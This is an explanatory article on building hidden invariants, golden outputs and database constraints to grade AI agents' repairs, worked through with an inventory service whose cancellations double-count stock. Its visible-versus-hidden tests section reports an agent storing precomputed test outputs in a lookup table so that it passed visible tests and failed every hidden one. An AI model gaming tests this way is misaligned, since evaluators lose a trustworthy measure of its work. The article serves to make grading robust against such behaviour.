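# Hidden invariants and golden outputs as acceptance criteria for automatically verified agent tasks

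## Judging a repair by what the system does

An automatically verified agent task is a task for an AI agent that comes with its own grading program. The agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and send requests to a running system. For example, a user might report that a web shop charges some customers twice. The agent looks for the cause, changes the code or the data, and stops when it concludes that the problem is fixed. The grading program then inspects the result and returns a pass or a fail without human review. Developers use such tasks to compare and train agents. Both uses need far more verdicts than people could give by reading code, and in both, a wrong repair that the grading program misses counts as a success.

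In the notation of *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes grading programs, T is the task statement, which covers everything the agent is told, including the request, the specification and any documents it is pointed to. E₀ is the initial state, including files and data. The agent's messages and tool calls form a trajectory τ, and running τ on E₀ produces the final state E_f. A verifier V receives some or all of τ, E₀ and E_f and returns the verdict. *Veritas* has to write V before any agent has tried the task, so V must handle repairs that nobody has seen yet. Benchmark builders usually have the advantage of a reference fix, a known correct solution they can use to build and test their checks.

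### The oracle problem

In software testing, the *oracle* is the part of a test that judges the outcome. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a predicate over what a tester did to a system and what the tester then observed. The predicate is true if the behaviour was acceptable. Observations include the system's output, its running time and the state of its database.

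The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining such a predicate. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function returns false for 1900, and to judge that answer one has to know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. That rule is common knowledge, but for most programs nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Testers therefore use partial oracles, such as the condition that every year reported as a leap year must be divisible by 4. This condition is correct and easy to check, but it also accepts a program that reports 1900 as a leap year, because 1900 is divisible by 4.

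Barr and colleagues compare an oracle D with an imaginary oracle G that is always right. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) implies G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) implies D(a)). A grading program that is not sound accepts some wrong fixes (false acceptances), and is too loose if it accepts many. One that is not complete rejects some correct fixes (false rejections), and is too strict if it rejects many. In general no oracle is both sound and complete, so whoever writes a grader has to choose which error to risk, and where.

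Mughal and Bilal list seven things one could cite to defend an oracle's pass or fail, among them a written specification, a separate implementation and the current code itself. An oracle based on the current code accepts whatever that code does now, so it can detect later changes but not existing faults. A repair task assumes that the current code is wrong somewhere, so the standard for the behaviour under repair has to come from the task statement or from a reference fix that agrees with it. For everything that worked before, the old behaviour is still a reasonable guide.

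### An order service with a fault

Take a small shop service that clients reach over HTTP, the request-and-reply protocol of the web. It keeps two tables:

- `products(id, received, stock)`
- `orders(id, product_id, qty, status)`

The column `received` counts the units of a product that ever came into the warehouse, and `stock` counts the units still free to sell. Twenty units of one product came in. Order A took 3 and order B took 5, so `stock` should be 12.

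To cancel an order, the service, without checking the order's `status`, adds its `qty` back to the product's `stock` and sets the status to cancelled. Cancelling order A once correctly raises the stock from 12 to 15. Cancelling it again, perhaps because the customer's phone lost the first reply and repeated the request, raises the stock to 18. Together with the 5 units in order B, that makes 23, three more than the shop received.

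The task statement describes this fault and states that a second cancellation "must change nothing". The agent also has one visible test, which it can read or run while it works. The test starts with a stock of 20, places one order, cancels it once and checks that the stock is 20 again.

Suppose three agents submit different fixes. R1 checks the order's status before changing the stock, and answers a repeated cancellation with 409, the HTTP status code for a request that conflicts with the resource's current state. R2 makes the same check but returns 200, the code for success, along with the cancelled order. Neither changes the data on the second cancellation. The task statement doesn't specify a reply, so both are correct.

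The fix W caps the stock at the number received, setting it to the smaller of `stock + qty` and `received`, but has no status check. W is wrong, but an agent could arrive at it in good faith. The visible test has a single order, and cancelling it twice under W leaves the stock at 20, so the fault seems to be gone. When order B is still open, the cap is too high to prevent the error.

| Version | Change to the cancellation | Visible test | Stock after cancelling A twice, B open |
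|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty service | none | passes | 18 |
| R1 | checks status, answers a repeat with 409 | passes | 15 |
| R2 | checks status, answers a repeat with 200 and the order | passes | 15 |
| W | caps stock at `received` | passes | 18 |

### Why visible tests are not enough

Even the unrepaired service passes the visible test, because a single cancellation always worked. A real project would have more tests, but they would not remove the weakness. As Sion and April (2026) argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a visible suite samples a small part of the possible inputs, so far more programs pass it than meet the specification. An agent that works until the tests pass will stop at the first program that passes, even if it doesn't meet the specification.

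*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 systems from written specifications, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests that exercised each feature alone. Hidden tests then combined the same features without adding requirements beyond the specification. Every model could reach a nearly perfect score on the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to grow with the size of the system. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, though with a lot of scatter.

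In one reported case, the agent Codex plainly cheated when asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version scored better on the visible tests, so it discarded the genuine compiler.

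But deliberate exploits like this were rare. Far more failures resembled one on a SQL database task, where agents wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each piece passed its own visible tests, but a query that used all three failed because the grouping code could not find columns that the join had brought in. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking", which seems too strong, since some of the combined features were simply hard to build. The cause hardly matters for grading, because the visible score overstated what the system could do either way. W belongs with the SQL database rather than with the lookup table.

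Giving the agent better visible tests has had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks.

Visible and hidden test results don't always differ. Sion and April had an agent build three small stateful services, five times each, and all 15 final programs passed every hidden test. Their specifications were precise and the agent was strong for the size of the job, so the result doesn't carry over to systems of tens of thousands of lines. The study also includes 46 faults that people or models planted in correct versions of the services. A validator checked that each faulty version passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one, so the faults show that such mistakes are easy to write but don't measure how often agents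 make them.

Tests that the agent writes for itself can also miss such faults. One of the services accepts payments with an idempotency key, a label that lets it recognise a repeated request and avoid charging twice, a problem much like the double cancellation. The specification ties the key to the user. The agent implemented this correctly in every run, but its own tests never exercised it. All of the agent's tests still passed when a planted fault tied the key to the login session instead of the user.

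### Hidden tests in SWE-bench

The best-known way of grading repairs with tests hidden from the agent comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of real bug reports. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are code changes proposed for maintainers to review, from 12 open-source Python projects. They kept those that had been merged, resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests before and after applying the rest of each change, and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

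The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. Its repair is then graded with two groups of tests, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) calls FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the developers' own fix, so they check that the reported problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix. They check that the repair broke nothing else, and using them assumes that the old code was correct in everything outside the issue. The median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. The agent sees neither group. A repair must pass both to count, but its code need not resemble the developers' fix.

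In the order service, a test that cancels A twice while B is open and expects a stock of 15 would be a fail-to-pass test. The visible test is a regression test because the faulty service already passes it, and adding more tests like it would not show that the fault had been repaired. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which builds tasks for tool-using agents, applies the fail-to-pass idea to stored data. It checks each target condition against the initial state and revises or replaces any that already hold.

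Later benchmarks have extended this arrangement to other languages, new features and longer tasks, as the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes. Hidden tests can still be wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term outcome validity for the property that a positive result really indicates success. It says that SWE-bench Verified, the human-screened subset of SWE-bench, lacks this property because an incorrect patch can still pass its tests. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench also found the opposite error, in which tests reject a correct patch. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes one source of this error, tests that check how a fix was written, for instance by calling a private method or expecting a name that the specification never mentions.

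### Four kinds of hidden check

A grader for a running service can avoid that last problem by not inspecting the code. It sends requests, reads the replies and queries the database, so two fixes that behave alike get the same verdict even if their code differs. A hidden check is any test, query or comparison that the grader uses and the agent cannot see. Besides ordinary tests, four kinds of hidden check are useful for systems that store data.

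An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system can properly reach. The check compares the stored data with this condition, and an invariant relating stock to open orders is enough to catch W. *AgentMercury* (2026), which generates simulated business systems for agents to work in, grades with hidden invariants as well as each task's own success conditions. Some span several services, and the simulated system need not enforce them while the agent works, because the grader can check them afterwards. Barr and colleagues class invariants as partial oracles because a violation proves a fault, but a state without violations may still be the wrong one.

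A database constraint is a rule in the schema, the database's description of its tables. The database checks every write against the rule and rejects any that would break it, such as one that sets `stock` below zero.

A golden response is a stored correct reply to a given request, and the check compares the repaired system's reply with it. If the stored reply were recorded from the faulty service, a wrong reply would count as correct for exactly the requests that the repair is meant to fix.

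A golden state is a stored record of what the database should contain after the task is done correctly, and the check compares it with what the database contains after the agent's work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows such as retail returns, uses this comparison in all 507 of its cases. The agent may reach the golden state by any route. The comparison also detects side effects, which are changes to stored data or to the outside world that were not part of the task, such as a duplicate support ticket or an edit to somebody else's order. The database does not record what the agent tells the customer, so 30 of the cases add a separate judgement of the final message.

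Graders commonly require every check to pass. *Davinci-Tool* writes the verdict as a product, v₁ × v₂ × … × v_J, in which each factor is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not. SWE-bench likewise requires both groups of tests to pass. Under this rule, adding a check can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass, so it can remove false acceptances but also introduce false rejections. For example, if the order service's grader also checks against a golden response recorded from R1, including its 409, R2 fails even though every row in its database is correct.

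## Deciding what a hidden check may require

R2 fails because its grader enforces a status code that nobody told the agent to use. To avoid this, the grader's author should first list everything the checks will enforce and note beside each requirement how the agent could have known about it. The source may be a sentence in the task statement, a contract documented in a file the agent can read, or an established convention of the codebase. If a requirement has no such source, the author can drop it or add it to the task statement.

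*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* uses a list of this kind to examine existing benchmarks. A language model lists what the hidden tests require, marks each requirement as specified, established by convention or existing code, or left open, and then rates the task on a four-point scale. For each open requirement, the model must also describe a reasonable, correct fix that would violate it. The underlying question is whether the tests would pass every correct fix written by competent developers who know the codebase and have read the specification, but have not seen the tests or the original fix.

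Readers can easily mistake what a specification suggests for what it states, so the list should quote the supporting text word for word. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), which studies test suites that agents write from specifications, has such a rule for the model that classifies test failures. To classify something as contradicting the specification, the model must quote the sentence it contradicts. If the quotation does not appear verbatim in the specification, the verdict is discarded. If the specification is vague or does not address the point, the model must record that instead.

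For the order service, the list could begin like this:

| What a check would enforce | Ground | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A repeated cancellation leaves the stock as it was | "must change nothing" | keep |
| Order B keeps its quantity and status when a client cancels A twice | follows from "must change nothing" | keep |
| A first cancellation returns the units to stock | visible test and existing behaviour | keep |
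| A repeated cancellation gets status code 409 | none | drop, or add to the statement |

The task statement never mentions order B, but it says a second cancellation must change nothing, so a fix that altered B during that cancellation would violate it. Taken literally, "nothing" also forbids logging the repeated request in a table, which a careful developer might well do. The author should either say in the statement whether logging is allowed or leave log tables out of the check.

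If other programs depend on the 409 status code, adding one sentence about it to the task statement makes it a fair requirement without revealing anything about the repair. If nothing depends on it, the check can accept either reply and test only the data.

### Hidden tests of a stated requirement

A grader has to keep some things from the agent. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accepts hiding test instances but not requirements. A task author may withhold the test code, inputs, edge cases and reference fix, but the standard by which the tests accept or reject an answer has to come from what the agent was told.

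If a specification requires correct handling of all valid JSON, a valid JSON file that the agent has never seen is a fair hidden test. If the specification requires support for JSON and CSV, but the tests also require YAML, the tests have added a requirement. Likewise, a requirement to write an error log does not justify a test that accepts only one exact, unpublished message.

A task in *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shows that a hidden scenario can be demanding without adding requirements to the task statement. The agent rebuilds the component that moves a game character. The statement requires the character to climb steps up to a set height from any direction, and not to treat taller obstacles as steps. In the public preview, the character approaches one step from one side. In a hidden scenario, it approaches from the opposite side and later meets a wall that is too high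 to climb. Code that handles only the preview's direction fails, but the agent could have known from the statement that it had to handle the others.

For the order service, hidden instances might cancel B twice, cancel A three times, or repeat a cancellation while several other orders are open. They all test the one sentence about a second cancellation.

Du and colleagues drew their distinction while auditing CooperBench, a benchmark in which agents add two interacting features to the same project and hidden tests score each pair of features as a unit. They found 38 separate mismatches between specifications and tests, which affected 183 of the 652 pairs. The YAML case is one. In another, the parameter is named `compress` in the specification but `compression` in the test. In a third, a feature must handle an error, and its test requires the exact text "Editing failed", which is not in the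 specification. This string affects 11 pairs because the feature appears in many of them.

They classify 21 of the mismatches, covering 111 pairs, as definite defects, and 12 more as ambiguities. In one ambiguity, the specification allows colons or hyphens as separators and doesn't say whether a user may mix them, but the tests reject mixtures. A task author has to correct the check or the statement to fix a definite defect, but can often resolve an ambiguity by adding one clarifying sentence.

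The total of 183 calls for caution because Du and colleagues did the audit while running their own multi-agent system on the same benchmark. Their system had failed 123 of the excluded pairs and passed only 21, with no official verdict on the rest. The exclusions moved it from half a percentage point behind the strongest published competitor to 4.7 points ahead. The mismatches are specific enough for anyone to check against the published specifications, and the distinction doesn't depend on how many there are.

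### Requirements that users leave unsaid

There is a serious case against demanding a written basis for everything a hidden check requires, because people who ask for work rarely list all they expect. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) aims to measure whether agents satisfy requirements that users expect but never state. In one example, a user turns on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment but may still want calls from emergency contacts to come through. An agent that only silences the phone follows the instruction but misses the intent. If the benchmark spelled out the exception, it could no longer test whether agents infer it.

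Software tasks carry many unstated expectations. Someone who reports a double cancellation doesn't add that customers should still be able to log in afterwards. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, observes that task authors routinely leave out what they expect any reader to infer. But a reference fix also contains behaviour that its author happened to write and that no reader could know about. Both kinds of behaviour appear in the fix but not in the task statement, so an author cannot tell them apart by looking at the fix.

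Koutian Wu's *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks* describes an argument over a benchmark task that asked for a model of photosynthesis. Solutions with scientifically defensible constants or equations failed the grader. Wu didn't want to put the constants in the task statement, because finding them was the scientific part of the work and the rest was just coding. The fix was to name the family of models that the grader expected and leave out the equations and numbers. Wu calls this hiding the answer without hiding the question, and says the statement should contain only enough to "make the target unique".

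By that standard, "a second cancellation must change nothing" is a good sentence because it specifies the required result without mentioning the order's status. "Check the status before changing the stock" would give away the repair. Sometimes no wording can specify the result without revealing the repair. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that for a minority of its issues, a specification strong enough to cover what the hidden tests check necessarily reveals more about the fix than the public report does. Leaving such a task out is probably better than grading the agent on something it had to guess.

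Other benchmarks let the agent obtain the missing requirements. *SWE-Clar* (2026) builds 100 tasks from commissions on the freelance platform Upwork. The initial request is incomplete, but the agent can question a simulated client who knows the full requirements. The tests check those same requirements, so an agent that fails to ask can fairly lose marks. *OCTAVE* (2026), a benchmark of game generation, gives the agent six requirements and withholds four more. The withheld requirements may cover edge cases and interactions between parts of the game, but they must follow from the task description and not introduce an unrelated new system. This safeguard is weaker than the one in *SWE-Clar* because people can disagree about what a description implies, whereas the client's answers are on record.

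### Rules found in project documents

A third way for a repair task to test for requirements missing from the request is to put them in documents that the agent has. Veit (2026) built 17 small JavaScript projects this way for *Good Tech, Messy Spec*. Each project contains a security fault, visible tests and two to four documents, such as an incident report, a security policy or a design specification. The request describes the fault, and three hidden checks per project enforce rules from the documents.

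One task involves a work-management service, used by several companies, with a fault that lets users see other companies' projects. The design document requires a request for another company's project to return 404 (not found) rather than 403 (forbidden), because 403 would confirm that the project exists. A fix that closes the leak but returns 403 passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. A hidden check on the kind of refusal can therefore be entirely fair when the documentation specifies it. If the order service had an API guide requiring 409 for requests that conflict with an order's state, the last row of the table above would change to "keep", and R2 would be a wrong fix.

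To test whether the checks depended on the documents, Veit reran 16 tasks without them. In 15, the model failed at least one hidden check it had passed with the documents. In one task, an incident report limits access tokens to five minutes, and without the report the model chose sixty. It still detected reused tokens, which it could know to do from general security practice. Anyone who writes document-based checks could run the same test, since a requirement that agents meet equally well without its document may not need the document. Veit ran each task only once without the documents, and in two tasks the model produced no valid code, so its failures there reveal little about particular rules.

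A junior developer who worked through three of the projects passed eight of nine hidden checks, and the one failure exposed a weakness in the check. The developer had made sure that only administrators could change the billing code, but the service silently ignored a forbidden change, and the hidden test required an error. Veit calls the choice defensible. The documents specify who may change the code but apparently not how the service should refuse, which is the same gap as in the 409 case. A check that attempts the forbidden change and then reads the stored billing code would have accepted either behavior.

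The developer also noticed that two of the documents contradicted each other. An agent can resolve such a conflict fairly only if the material it can read includes a rule for which document takes precedence. Otherwise, the check's author has chosen one without telling the agent.

### Conventions and guesses

A codebase convention is harder to pin down than a sentence in a document, but a hidden check can rely on one if the agent can find it in the files and it gives a single answer for the case at hand. Suppose the order service already returns 409 when a client tries to pay for an order that has been paid or ship one that has been shipped. A developer would reasonably treat a repeated cancellation the same way, and the check's author can cite both places in the code as support. If one of those requests returns 409 and the other returns 200, the agent can only guess what a repeated cancellation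 should return.

A hidden test can even conflict with how the existing code behaves. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes an issue in the web framework Django, where a date field crashed on an extremely large year. The only requested change was to stop the crash, but the hidden test required the exact result "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values would have stopped the crash and matched how the field already treated other invalid dates, but it would have failed the test.

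Agents' behavior can help settle doubtful cases when it agrees with the test. A few tasks in the same study required an unstated detail, such as a fixed order for a list after removing duplicates, but nearly all the leading agents passed them, apparently because they shared the convention.

Failures are much harder to interpret. In Veit's project-management task, both models (Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4) left the billing code unprotected in all eight runs, though the documents stated the rule. *SETA* (2026), which builds command-line tasks for agents, reports five runs that all failed the same two tests of a JSON report. Those tests required four specific names and values that were not in the instruction. The results look alike, and only reading the text shows that the agents were at fault in Veit's task and the tests were at fault in the *SETA* task. An author can therefore use low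 pass rates to choose which entries on the list to reread, but not to determine whether an entry has a ground.

### Letting others review the list

Authors are bad at spotting their own unstated assumptions. In the *SETA* task, one agent wrote both the reference solution and the tests, so the two agreed on the four literals, and running the solution against the tests revealed no problem. The benchmark's builders also asked that agent to check its instruction for ambiguity, but this consistently failed because the agent treated its own conventions as self-evident.

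*VerifierBench* (2026) gives a similar example from a grading program written by a model. The grader rejected any call that left out a certain value, even though the tool's definition supplied a default. The model had tested its grader, but all of its correct examples included the value. The grader rejected four of nine hidden examples of correct behaviour. An author can look for this kind of mistake by writing, for each requirement on the list, an otherwise correct fix that doesn't meet it.

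*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports the most extensive review by outsiders. In this benchmark, agents carry out 20 successive requests on the same project. The tests came from the projects' histories, and a language model wrote each specification from them, so the grounds for what the tests required were written after the tests. Three reviewer models from different developers then judged whether the specification gave a competent engineer all the publicly relevant behaviour that the hidden tests needed, without dictating the internals. The reviewers could see the existing code and the hidden tests but not the reference fix, which might have made its particular choices look like the natural ones.

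A specification passed only if all three reviewers accepted exactly the same text. Of 6,688 specifications, 4,989 (74.6%) passed in the first round. The strictest reviewer called 21.5% insufficient and the other two 10.6% and 12.0%, so a single reviewer could have accepted many specifications that another would have rejected. For the remaining 1,699, the reviewers listed 8,539 pieces of missing information. Models rewrote most of these specifications, the new versions went through another review, and Cuadron and Gupta discarded the 62 still in dispute.

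An important acknowledged limit is that the model that wrote the specifications and the models that reviewed them had all seen the hidden tests. Someone who knows the expected answer can easily find it in a sentence that would leave a newcomer unsure. No human has reviewed a sample yet, though a review is planned.

Attempts by agents that have not seen the tests provide a more independent check. Before the review, Cuadron and Gupta had two models try the specifications this way, and at least one of them solved 78% of those in the final benchmark. One in five remained unsolved after 16 attempts. Cuadron and Gupta kept these, reasoning that a task can be hard without being unfair, and relied on the reviewers to distinguish hard tasks from unfair ones.

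The reviewers missed some cases. After the evaluation runs, Cuadron and Gupta removed 14 more sequences of requests, from six projects. In each, a model had passed a hidden test when it built on the developers' earlier code but failed the same test when it built on its own earlier code. The test relied on how the developers had implemented an earlier request, though the specification for that request didn't require that implementation.

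## Writing invariants and database constraints

Once an author has a list of justified requirements, each one has to become something a program can evaluate. Invariants are a convenient place to start because they need no recorded answers. The author works them out from what the data mean. In the order service, every unit that ever arrived is either free to sell or part of an order that nobody has cancelled, so for each product

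`stock` + quantity in open orders = `received`.

The agent must be able to know this too, so the task statement or the documentation of the tables has to define the columns.

### What counts as an invariant

A state is properly reachable if a correct service can get to it from a permitted starting state by handling zero or more requests. A condition I is an invariant if I(s) is true for every properly reachable state s. The definition refers to a correct service because a faulty one can also reach states where I is false, and the check has to find those states.

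A condition is an invariant if it holds in every starting state and no correctly handled request can break it. Placing an order for q units takes q from the stock and adds q to the open orders. A first cancellation does the reverse. A delivery of n units adds n to both `stock` and `received`, and a repeated cancellation changes nothing. The two sides therefore stay equal. The faulty service adds q to the stock on a repeated cancellation without taking anything from the open orders, so the left side grows by q each time. For order A, which has 3 units, the sum is 23 after the second cancellation and 26 after the third.

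Going through the requests one by one can also expose a mistake in the condition itself. Suppose the service marks some orders as shipped. If the check counts only orders whose status is `open`, each shipment lowers the left side while `received` stays the same, and a correct service fails. The condition has to count every order that is not cancelled as open.

### Goal conditions and the initial state

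A goal condition describes the result a task should produce. If an agent has to cancel order A for a customer, the goal condition is that A's status is cancelled. This condition is false at the start and must be true at the end, whereas an invariant must be true at both points.

Because of this difference, the author can test goal conditions before any agent starts. A goal condition that already holds would pass an agent that did nothing, so *Davinci-Tool* first evaluates its target conditions on the initial state. The usual cause is the seeded data, the rows that the author puts in the database beforehand. *CrossEnv* (2026), which builds tasks that span several systems, plans the seeded data together with the reference actions and never inserts a record that the agent is supposed to create. A record that the agent has to read, update or delete must either exist at the start or come from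 an earlier action, since otherwise no agent could reach the goal.

Repair tasks apply the fail-to-pass rule instead. When the grader sends its requests to the unrepaired service, at least one check must fail.

An invariant should be true in the initial state. If it is false there, the seeded data already break the rule, and every correct fix will fail. This can easily happen when an author copies the database of a shop whose customers have been cancelling twice for months. If the task also asks the agent to correct the existing figures, the equation is a goal condition and should be false at the start. Otherwise, the author has to clean the data first.

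Invariants cannot replace goal conditions, because a service that refuses every cancellation satisfies the equation. With orders A and B both still open, the stock of 12 and the 8 held by the orders still add up to 20. Checking that cancelling works requires a goal condition, such as a stock of 15 after the first cancellation.

An invariant also proves nothing if no request in the test could break it. A grader that only lists products and orders will find that the equation holds on the faulty service, on W and on any other version. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) combines goal conditions with invariants, such as that recorded refunds match the money actually paid out. Of 30 complete runs by two models, 23 passed on the goal conditions alone, and the same 23 passed the full set. The added checks only reclassified five of the seven failures as undecided. These totals don't show whether the agents respected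 the invariants or rarely had an opportunity to violate them.

### Six useful families

Most invariants for systems that store data fall into a few families. In the table below, each SQL query returns the rows that break the rule, so an empty result is a pass. The table `orders_before` is a copy of `orders` that the grader makes before sending a request, and `payments` belongs to a service that charges customers and stores a retry key with each charge.

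| Family | Query or pseudocode |
|---|---|
| Conservation of a total | for each product: `stock + sum(qty of orders not cancelled) <> received` |
| Uniqueness | `SELECT user_id, retry_key FROM payments GROUP BY user_id, retry_key HAVING COUNT(*) > 1` |
| Referential integrity | `SELECT o.id FROM orders o LEFT JOIN products p ON p.id = o.product_id WHERE p.id IS NULL` |
| Legal status transitions | `SELECT o.id FROM orders_before b JOIN orders o ON o.id = b.id WHERE b.status = 'cancelled' AND o.status <> 'cancelled'` |
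| Isolation between users | `for d in list_documents(as_user=A): assert d.owner == A` |
| No effect on repetition | `cancel(A); s1 = read_state(); cancel(A); assert read_state() == s1` |

A conservation check is reliable only to the extent that its two sides are independent. Suppose an agent changes the order service to recalculate `received` as stock plus open orders after every cancellation. The equation then always holds, even though the database now records 23 units received. The grader seeded 20 units and sent no deliveries, so it should also check that `received` is still 20. Gao's refund check avoids this problem by comparing recorded refunds with a settled amount that the agent cannot see.

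A uniqueness check has to use the right columns. In the payment fault that Sion and April planted, the key depends on the session, so a customer who logs in again and repeats a payment is charged twice. The query in the table finds both charges because it groups by user. Grouping by session would repeat the fault, since the two charges would fall into separate groups and the query would miss the duplicate.

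Referential integrity means that every reference leads to an existing row, but that row may be the wrong one. If an order for shoes now points to a hat, the check still passes as long as the hat exists.

A rule about status transitions is a condition on two successive states, T(s, s′), because a single state often doesn't show the error. Sion and April give the example of refunding a payment that the service never collected. A refunded payment looks normal in a database, and only its previous status shows that this one is wrong. The grader therefore needs a copy of the earlier state or a history that the service cannot rewrite.

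Isolation between users has to hold along every path to the data. Sion and April illustrate this with a contract for a document service, under which no request by one user may return another user's document, whether directly or through a list, a search, a later page of results or an export. A developer could easily protect direct requests and forget the export, and a check that requests one document by its number would not detect the leak.

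The last family covers operations that have the same effect whether a client sends them once or several times. If f is the operation and s is the state, f(f(s)) = f(s). This equation directly translates "a second cancellation must change nothing", and you can check it without knowing what the columns mean. But `read_state` must leave out log tables unless the task statement covers them.

### The conservation check at work

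Written out in full, the query for the order service is:

```sql
SELECT p.id
FROM products p
WHERE p.stock
      + COALESCE((SELECT SUM(o.qty) FROM orders o
                  WHERE o.product_id = p.id
                    AND o.status <> 'cancelled'), 0)
      <> p.received;
```

If a product has no open orders, SQL's `SUM` returns NULL (no value) instead of 0, so the query uses `COALESCE` to replace the NULL with 0. Without `COALESCE`, adding NULL to the stock would give NULL, comparing that with `received` would give NULL again, and the `WHERE` clause would drop the row. The query would then miss any violation involving a product without open orders.

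The query compares each product separately. A single total for the whole shop would miss a fix that returns order A's units to the wrong product, because the surplus on one product would cancel the shortage on the other.

The next table shows the result after a client cancels A twice, first with A as the only order and then with B still open. The last column gives the result of `stock <= received`, a weaker rule that the database could enforce by itself.

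| Orders | Version | Stock | Open quantity | Sum | Conservation (must be 20) | `stock <= received` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | faulty service | 23 | 0 | 23 | violated | violated |
| A only | W | 20 | 0 | 20 | holds | holds |
| A only | R1, R2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | holds | holds |
| A and B | faulty service | 18 | 5 | 23 | violated | holds |
| A and B | W | 18 | 5 | 23 | violated | holds |
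| A and B | R1, R2 | 15 | 5 | 20 | holds | holds |

With A alone, the conservation check catches the original fault but accepts W. An author who ran the check only on the unrepaired service would see it fail, as it should, and might conclude that the check was finished.

To expose W, the seeded data need at least one other open order for the product, of any size. Let O be the quantity in other open orders for the product and q the quantity in the order that the client cancels twice. After the first cancellation, the stock is correctly `received` − O. On the second, W raises it to the smaller of `received` − O + q and `received`, so the surplus is the smaller of q and O. In the example, q is 3 and O is 5, so the sum is 3 too high. If B held only 2 units, the sum would be 2 too high. With no other open order, there would be no surplus and W would go undetected. The repetition check has the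 same weakness, because with A alone the stock under W is 20 both before and after the second cancellation.

Data that make a task possible may not expose wrong fixes. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model generate 1,000 simulated services. They found that tables alone were not enough because many tasks query or update existing records, so the model also created records to meet each task's preconditions. The services average 129 records across 18.5 tables, or about seven per table. Order A alone would satisfy the precondition "there is an order to cancel", and Order B is there only because somebody considered how a repair might go wrong.

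### What database constraints can enforce

An author can put some invariants into the schema as constraints, so that the database enforces them itself.

A `CHECK` constraint is a condition on the values in a row, such as `CHECK (stock >= 0)`. `UNIQUE` forbids two rows with the same value in a column or combination of columns, though most databases allow any number of rows in which that value is missing. `FOREIGN KEY` requires a value such as `orders.product_id` to exist in the table it refers to (referential integrity). A trigger is a procedure that the database runs whenever a statement changes a table. It can query other tables and compare a row's old and new values, so it can stop a cancelled order from being reopened.

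In most databases, a `CHECK` constraint can use only the columns of the row being checked. The conservation rule combines a product with all its orders, so no ordinary `CHECK` can express it. The nearest approximation is `CHECK (stock <= received)`, which accepts a stock of 18 because `received` is 20. W puts the same rule into the service's code, where it fails for the same reason.

A trigger could calculate the sum, but it has to do so at the right moment. When the service correctly cancels A for the first time, with B open, it raises the stock from 12 to 15 and then marks A as cancelled. Between those two writes, A still counts as open, so the sum is 15 + 8 = 23, the same number that the fault produces. A trigger that ran after the first write would reject this correct cancellation.

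Databases deal with such intermediate states by grouping writes into transactions, so that all the writes in a transaction take effect or none do. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) explains that consistency means a transaction never leaves the database violating its integrity constraints. A constraint may be broken during the transaction as long as it holds at the end. Some databases, including PostgreSQL, can postpone a trigger until then. Even a postponed trigger can miss an error if two transactions run at once and neither can see the other's changes.

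### Installing a constraint or running a query

An author can grade with a rule by adding it to the database before the run or by querying the data afterwards. Adding it changes the system under test. Suppose the grader installs a deferred trigger for the conservation rule and then tests W. On the second cancellation, W tries to raise the stock to 18, the trigger rejects the change, and the database rolls back the whole transaction, leaving the stock at 15. The client gets an error, but every check of the stored data passes because the grader's trigger has prevented the fault that W failed to fix.

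*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) studies how to validate the lasting effects of agents' work. Its PostgreSQL runs use a transaction that aborts when a statement causes an error. In some of its test cases, database triggers alter the resulting state while the agent's submitted SQL stays the same, so a grader could not determine what the database contains by reading only that SQL.

An agent that can inspect the schema can also read any installed constraint, so the check is no longer hidden. The constraint can also reject a correct fix that temporarily enters a forbidden state, for instance by writing the stock and the status in separate transactions.

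A query that runs afterwards has none of these effects. It also returns the offending product, which helps an author investigate a surprising verdict. A constraint that was in the database from the start is different, because it is part of the system the agent has to repair. An agent may also add a constraint as part of its fix, and the grader should then judge the resulting behaviour.

A query for violating rows finds none in an empty table, so a fix that deleted every product would pass the conservation query. For the order service, the grader could also require that the seeded products and orders still exist. *DataSpace* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, verifies primary and foreign keys in the databases it prepares and compares each table's row count with the expected number. The comparison detects rows that were lost without an error when type conversion or duplicate handling went wrong.

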